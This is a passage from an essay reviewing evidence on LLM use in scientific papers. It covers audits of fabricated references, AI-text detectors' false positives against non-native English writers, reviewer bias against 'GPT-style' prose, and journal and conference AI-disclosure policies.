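Of the papers with fake references, 91 per cent had only one or two. The worst cases look like fraud or extreme carelessness. In one paper on urinary tract surgery, 18 of 30 references were made up, each tailored to the topic and attributed to real urologists. Eleven papers in one surgical journal, all listing the same two authors, contained 15 fabricated references in total, a pattern consistent with a paper mill. Review articles, which doctors often rely on, were 57 per cent more likely than other papers to contain a fake reference.

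Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, counted fabricated references in a different way. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles were impossible to find even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or sources that the databases do not cover, so the team counted only the excess over that earlier rate as fabricated.

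| Source | Papers | References | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

They estimate that the four sources gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued.

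The two audits' estimates of the rate of fabricated references in PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 20. Zhao and colleagues' figure is 0.27 per cent, or one reference in 370. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, which is roughly one reference in 7,600, given about 39 verified references per paper.

Topaz's team probably missed most of the fakes. As Practical Neurology notes, they left out references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper is unlikely to have one. They found that 91 per cent of the flagged references were fake, but did not measure how many fakes the method missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if authors have started citing more sources that databases cover poorly. Zhao's team removed references that did not look academic, but papers in small or non-English journals could still count as missing.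 The true rate is probably between the two estimates. Both audits found that the sharp rise began in mid-2024.

Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3 per cent of those references were still there. Rates of such references were highest in the least selective tenth of biomedical journals and lowest in the most selective tenth, with no clear trend in between. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had about 4.5 times as many fabricated references as those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of all the fabricated references were in accepted papers.

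We can't yet say whether non-native authors are more likely to cite papers that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues compare authors by experience, team size and field, but not by country or first language, and the press coverage of the *Lancet* letter includes no national figures. A breakdown by country would need care, because authors who cite work in their own language would have more real references that don't turn up in the databases.

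The available evidence suggests that fabricated references are linked to inexperience. Last authors on papers with fabricated references had published far less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, from 27 per cent less in PubMed Central to 73 per cent less on SSRN. Small teams and solo authors also had higher rates of fabricated references. On arXiv, fabricated references were more common in subfields with more LLM use (correlation 0.44) and in papers with stronger signs of LLM writing.

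Heavy use of LLMs for language editing need not lead to fake references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial LLMs and found no formal citations in the 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for them. This is indirect evidence because the prompts were not editing requests, but in the editing tests, LLMs were more likely to delete references than to add them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise in fake references came after the spread of LLM writing because LLMs did not have search and research functions at first. A fake reference is therefore better evidence that someone used an LLM to find sources or draft text than that a non-native author used one to correct their English.

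Experts disagree about how much a fake reference undermines the rest of a paper. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper that contains one, because authors are responsible for everything they sign. David Resnik, who works on research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision depends on what the reference supports. Topaz agrees and would correct, rather than retract, papers in which the fake reference is incidental. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 per cent of the affected papers.

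### References that exist but don't support the claim

Citations of real papers that do not support the author's claim are much harder to count than invented references, because somebody has to find each cited paper, read the relevant part and judge whether it supports the sentence. Zhao and colleagues think these citations are more common than invented references, and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that they are the more important problem. Neither of the large audits tried to measure them.

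There are some indirect signs in citations. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors adopted LLMs, they cited 11.9 per cent more books, and their references were about four and a half months newer on average and slightly less cited. This could mean that LLMs help people to read more widely, or that authors cite suggestions they have not read. Books are especially hard for a referee to check. Mathijs De Vaan, a member of the team, says in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that they had confirmed only that the cited works existed and could not evaluate whether the citations were appropriate.

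Zhao and colleagues, however, found that in papers with at least one fabricated reference, the real references went more often to authors who were already productive and highly cited than the references in similar papers did. An author who kept a fake reference probably accepted other suggestions from the LLM too, and so may not have read some of the real references either. The data can't show whether those references support the text.

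The same AIChE article cites a test in which AI tools for legal research gave wrong answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Some of these answers cited a real source for a claim that wasn't in it. The figure describes the tools' output before a lawyer or author had checked it, so we can't infer from it how often such errors get into scientific papers.

People also made errors in references long before LLMs. According to Topaz's team, reviews found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, including minor ones such as a wrong year. An audit would therefore have to show that unsupported citations have become more common since ChatGPT, not just that they exist. Suppose LLMs have raised the share of misleading citations from 10 to 12 per cent. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 3,800 citations from before ChatGPT and as many from after it. At 20 minutes each, checking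 them would take one person more than a year of full-time work, and comparing native with non-native authors would take at least twice as long.

Overstated findings are even harder to check. A checker would need the paper's data as well as its text, and experts often disagree about how strong a claim the data allow. Some overstatement also predates LLMs, since Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions in 20 of 100 original medical abstracts. Researchers could compare the abstracts of clinical trials with the results posted in public registries to see whether the published claims have grown stronger since 2022. Most other fields have no such outside record, so a checker would have to compare the abstract with the paper's own tables.

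## Suspicion of polished prose, detectors and disclosure

In the trial by Feld and colleagues, economists judged research more favorably when human editors had polished the English, but they didn't know about the editing. Reviewers today often suspect that smooth prose came from a chatbot. Some conferences screen submissions with AI detectors, and most leading journals ask authors to declare their use of AI. Any of these could reduce the benefit that non-native authors get from better English.

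### How reviewers react to "GPT style"

*You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. Papers got lower ratings, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it when more of their authors worked in countries whose students must take an English test to enter American universities. The gaps remained after Lepp and Smith adjusted for what the reviewers wrote about the research itself. They narrowed slightly after ChatGPT came out, but the change was statistically clear only for authors at Chinese institutions, whose papers no longer got lower ratings than other papers. The data end with the 2024 conference, so they cover little of the period of heavy LLM use.

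To find out why so little had changed, Lepp interviewed 14 people involved in the conference, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Several said they used to take grammatical errors as a sign that an author was not a native speaker, and that this lowered their opinion of the science. Now they looked for words such as "delve", flowery language and repetition. One reviewer said that a paper mostly in "GPT-style" left a negative impression, because non-native speakers use ChatGPT more and are less likely to notice its odd phrases. Another admitted distrusting both faulty English and AI-sounding English, and then laughed: "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" The interviewees were a small group of volunteers, so their accounts can't show how common these reactions are.

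One interviewee said that senior students and the supervisor used to correct the interviewee's wording, but now comment only on the larger points and leave the paraphrasing and grammar to the interviewee. Those colleagues knew the research and could have noticed when a correction changed a claim.

Reviewers' suspicions are often wrong. Akpinar and colleagues asked 33 of their readers to say whether an abstract was human-written, LLM-edited or entirely LLM-written. The readers were right in 35 of 98 cases, about as often as random guessing would be, and took 20 of the 33 entirely LLM-written abstracts for human work. One reader first thought a "non-English speaker" had written a human-written abstract, then decided that an LLM might have written it. In a smaller study, *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that 17 experienced reviewers also struggled to tell human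 from AI-assisted writing. These reviewers found the AI-assisted passages more readable but lacking in research details and the authors' reflections.

Papers with strong signs of LLM use get lower review scores, but this doesn't show that reviewers are prejudiced. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025, counting only reviews with little sign of LLM use. LLM-assisted papers had an average rating of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for the others. Their soundness scores were 0.36 points lower and their presentation scores 0.31 points lower. Weaker research would produce this pattern, and so would reviewers who let their dislike of the prose affect every score. Sharma and colleagues found more LLM-assisted papers among the weaker submissions, but they can't separate the two explanations.

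### The 2023 finding on detectors

AI detectors became known for treating non-native authors unfairly after *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one wrongly flagged 89.

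Many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. LLM-written text scores low, but so does the writing of someone with a small English vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' word choices more native-like, and the error rate fell from 61 to 12 per cent. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the error rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent.

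The result is now mainly of historical interest. The samples were small, most of the detectors were built around GPT-2, a model from 2019, and exam essays are very different from papers. Liang and colleagues found that ICLR abstracts from before ChatGPT had lower perplexity when the authors worked in non-English-speaking countries, but they didn't measure how often detectors flagged those abstracts. The company Turnitin replied that its own detector was biased only on texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), but many abstracts are shorter than that.

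### Tests of newer detectors

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, before and after native speakers edited them for the company Wordvice. The table shows results for five of the detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022. Hardly anyone could have used an LLM then, so nearly every "AI" label was an error.

| Detector | Wrongly labelled AI, original | Wrongly labelled AI, after human editing |
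|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Human editing made some detectors more suspicious and others less, so an author can't know whether paying an editor will help. The overall error rates are less informative because Park and colleagues used an unadjusted cut-off score of 0.5 for every detector, and they warn that other cut-offs would give different rates. They had no native writers for comparison, and more than a third of the documents were admissions essays and similar texts. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited English.

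The cut-off makes a large difference. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) also tested Fast-DetectGPT in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, but chose a cut-off that produced no errors on a set of human-written texts. With that cut-off, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of other human texts. The team took 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, had LLMs polish them for grammar, flow and clarity, and had LLMs write whole reviews. They also tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero.

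| Labelled "AI" | Human-written | Human-written, LLM-polished | Entirely LLM-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 3.4% | 95.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.2% | 4.6% | 70% |

With commercial detectors, polishing text with ChatGPT protected non-native writers from false accusations in 2023, but now polishing occasionally triggers them. Error rates were similar for text translated by an LLM, which matters to authors who draft in their own language. Light, Grammarly-style corrections did not cause the same problem. Detectors were more likely to flag text when the prompt didn't tell the LLM to preserve the content, partly because the LLM then added its own material.

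The test used short reviews instead of papers and did not compare native with non-native authors. Pangram and GPTZero may also have been trained on the old reviews, which would make them look more accurate on human text than they are. Even so, they appear far more accurate than the detectors of 2023.

NeurIPS used the AI detector Pangram to help decide which submissions to reject from its 2026 track for position papers. It rejected 178 without review, or 18.4 per cent of the total, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The organisers used Pangram to measure how much of each paper read as AI-generated, and said they had run several analyses to rule out significant numbers of false positives.

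Saha and colleagues think merely polished papers would rarely have been rejected, because a paper could be rejected only if at least half of its passages looked AI-generated. Suppose a paper has 20 passages and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 3.1 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in a billion. But one author's style runs through the whole paper, so a passage is more likely to be wrongly flagged if the one before it was. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could be stronger for authors who have an LLM polish every paragraph.

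Unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector also can't provide a source as evidence for its result. Taubenheim reports that non-native English-speaking researchers have complained of being falsely flagged, and advises authors to keep their first drafts and a record of any AI help.

### What the rules require

Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, have held that AI tools cannot be authors and that researchers must declare using them. He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that 3,556 allowed AI but required disclosure, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. According to Taubenheim, most publishers permit light AI editing for grammar, concision and clarity, as long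 as authors disclose it and remain responsible for the text.

Conference rules are similar but often vaguer. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, and 21 of those 35 used the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM requires authors to disclose fully any use of AI to create content and tells those who are unsure to "err on the side of caution". Mohapatra and Pruthi also read the policies of four large societies, none of which specified what details a disclosure should contain. ICLR requires authors to disclose LLM use and holds them responsible for what the LLM produces. It also forbids false or misleading claims, whether or not an LLM wrote them.

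These policies define language editing by its purpose, so an author who asked only for better grammar could honestly report "language editing" even if the model also strengthened a claim, as happened in the editing experiments. The policies hold the author responsible for that claim but don't help readers find it.

### What authors disclose

He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1 per cent, disclosed AI writing help. They probably missed many declarations, because journals often want these in a separate section before the references. Xu's figure for Elsevier journals is higher, at 1.6 per cent, but still far below any estimate of actual LLM use. He and Bu also found that LLM use grew just as quickly in journals with AI policies as in those without.

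Disclosure is much more common at conferences that ask for it prominently. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64 per cent of the 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026, which encouraged a separate section for them, and in 40 per cent of the papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference where authors could disclose in the submission checklist. Editing was the most common purpose, mentioned in 96.5 per cent of the ICLR statements, while translation was mentioned in 1.6 per cent. Only 23 per cent of the ICLR statements said that the authors took responsibility for the result. One statement that did so appeared word for word in 95 unrelated submissions, so readers can learn very little from it about how any of those papers was written.

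They also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (not necessary) to 5 (always necessary). Editing for readability scored below 2.5, translation 3.31 and generating synthetic data 4.02. Ratings rose by about half a point when respondents imagined an author who only loosely checked the LLM's work. Respondents therefore saw the least need to disclose editing for readability, the use that authors disclose most often.

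### Does disclosure change how readers judge a paper?

Evidence on how readers respond to disclosed AI use is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues review experiments, most of them outside science, in which people trusted work less after learning that AI had helped with it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) warns that a bare statement of AI use may lower readers' expectations before they can see how carefully the author checked the output. This warning is based on a study of non-experts, so editors or referees might react differently.

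In the abstract experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who were told where each text came from trusted the abstracts more than readers who had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in LLM-edited abstracts was 0.83 among informed readers and 0.28 among those guessing. For human-written abstracts, the averages were 0.78 and 0.38. Given a choice between the three versions, 55 per cent of the informed readers chose the edited one, while those guessing showed no clear preference. The informed readers also commented more on results and missing numbers, and less on whether the style seemed human.

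This supports disclosure, but only if everyone discloses, because the informed readers knew the origin of every abstract. A reviewer might see one paper with a disclosure statement and four without, and wrongly conclude that only the author who disclosed had used an LLM.

Disclosing language help can also reveal that an author is not a native speaker. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore suggest hiding these disclosures from reviewers until the review is over. They add that disclosing in advance could help authors whose papers a detector later wrongly flags. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that authors should decide whether to disclose.

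### Strict and lax rules

Editors have good reasons to want strict rules on AI use. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written submissions were much more likely to be rejected, and editors still had to read them. A reader who knows that an LLM drafted the Discussion can check its claims against the tables more carefully.

But even a detector that treats all authors equally would harm non-native authors more, because more of them use LLMs. Suppose it wrongly flags 3 per cent of papers whose authors used an LLM only for polishing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that LLMs were used in some way in 72 per cent of papers from non-native English-speaking countries and 37 per cent from native ones. If all of that use were polishing, the detector would wrongly flag about 22 per 1,000 non-native papers and 11 per 1,000 native ones. Non-native authors who then avoided LLMs would again face the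 complaints about their English that they faced before ChatGPT.

Lax rules spare them this but leave readers with no idea which passages to check. Current disclosure rules do little better, since a statement that an LLM "improved readability" applies to the whole paper. An author who kept the draft from before the LLM's edits could give the editor both versions if a question arose. This would show what the LLM had changed and help a wrongly accused author. Keeping a file takes almost no effort, but comparing two versions takes time, and a dishonest author could fake a draft.

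Checks on content avoid much of the conflict. ICLR rejected every 2026 submission with confirmed hallucinated references and let authors appeal. An invented reference is wrong whoever wrote the paper, so enforcing this rule doesn't require judging the English. Checking whether the conclusions match the data is equally neutral but takes far longer.

### Judging the language and the science separately

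Taubenheim wants reviewers to assess the science first and then work with authors on the wording, and suggests that publishers could make language review a separate step. Hadan and colleagues recommend guidelines telling reviewers to judge the research regardless of the tools used to write the text. Mu, an academic, complained in the Times Higher Education article *‘Linguistic snobbery’ in peer review ‘hurts new researchers’* of reviewers who object to "the colour of the language" instead of the scholarship.

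Telling reviewers to judge the research and not the writing probably won't be enough, since the economists in the editing trial were already doing that. ICLR's review form has separate scores for presentation and soundness, and LLM-assisted papers did worse on both. Journals could separate the two more strictly by having different people assess them, or by having referees assess the methods, tables and figures before reading the Discussion. They could test this by randomly assigning papers to the usual process or the new one and comparing the results for native and non-native English writers.

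Language review and scientific review also can't be separated completely. Choosing between "may reduce" and "reduces" is a scientific decision, and a language reviewer who doesn't know the data could easily approve the wrong one. Referees would have to keep responsibility for hedges, scope and causal wording, while someone else could handle style and grammar, such as missing articles. Non-native authors would lose little under that division, because a referee can compare a claim with a table without considering whether the sentence sounds like ChatGPT.
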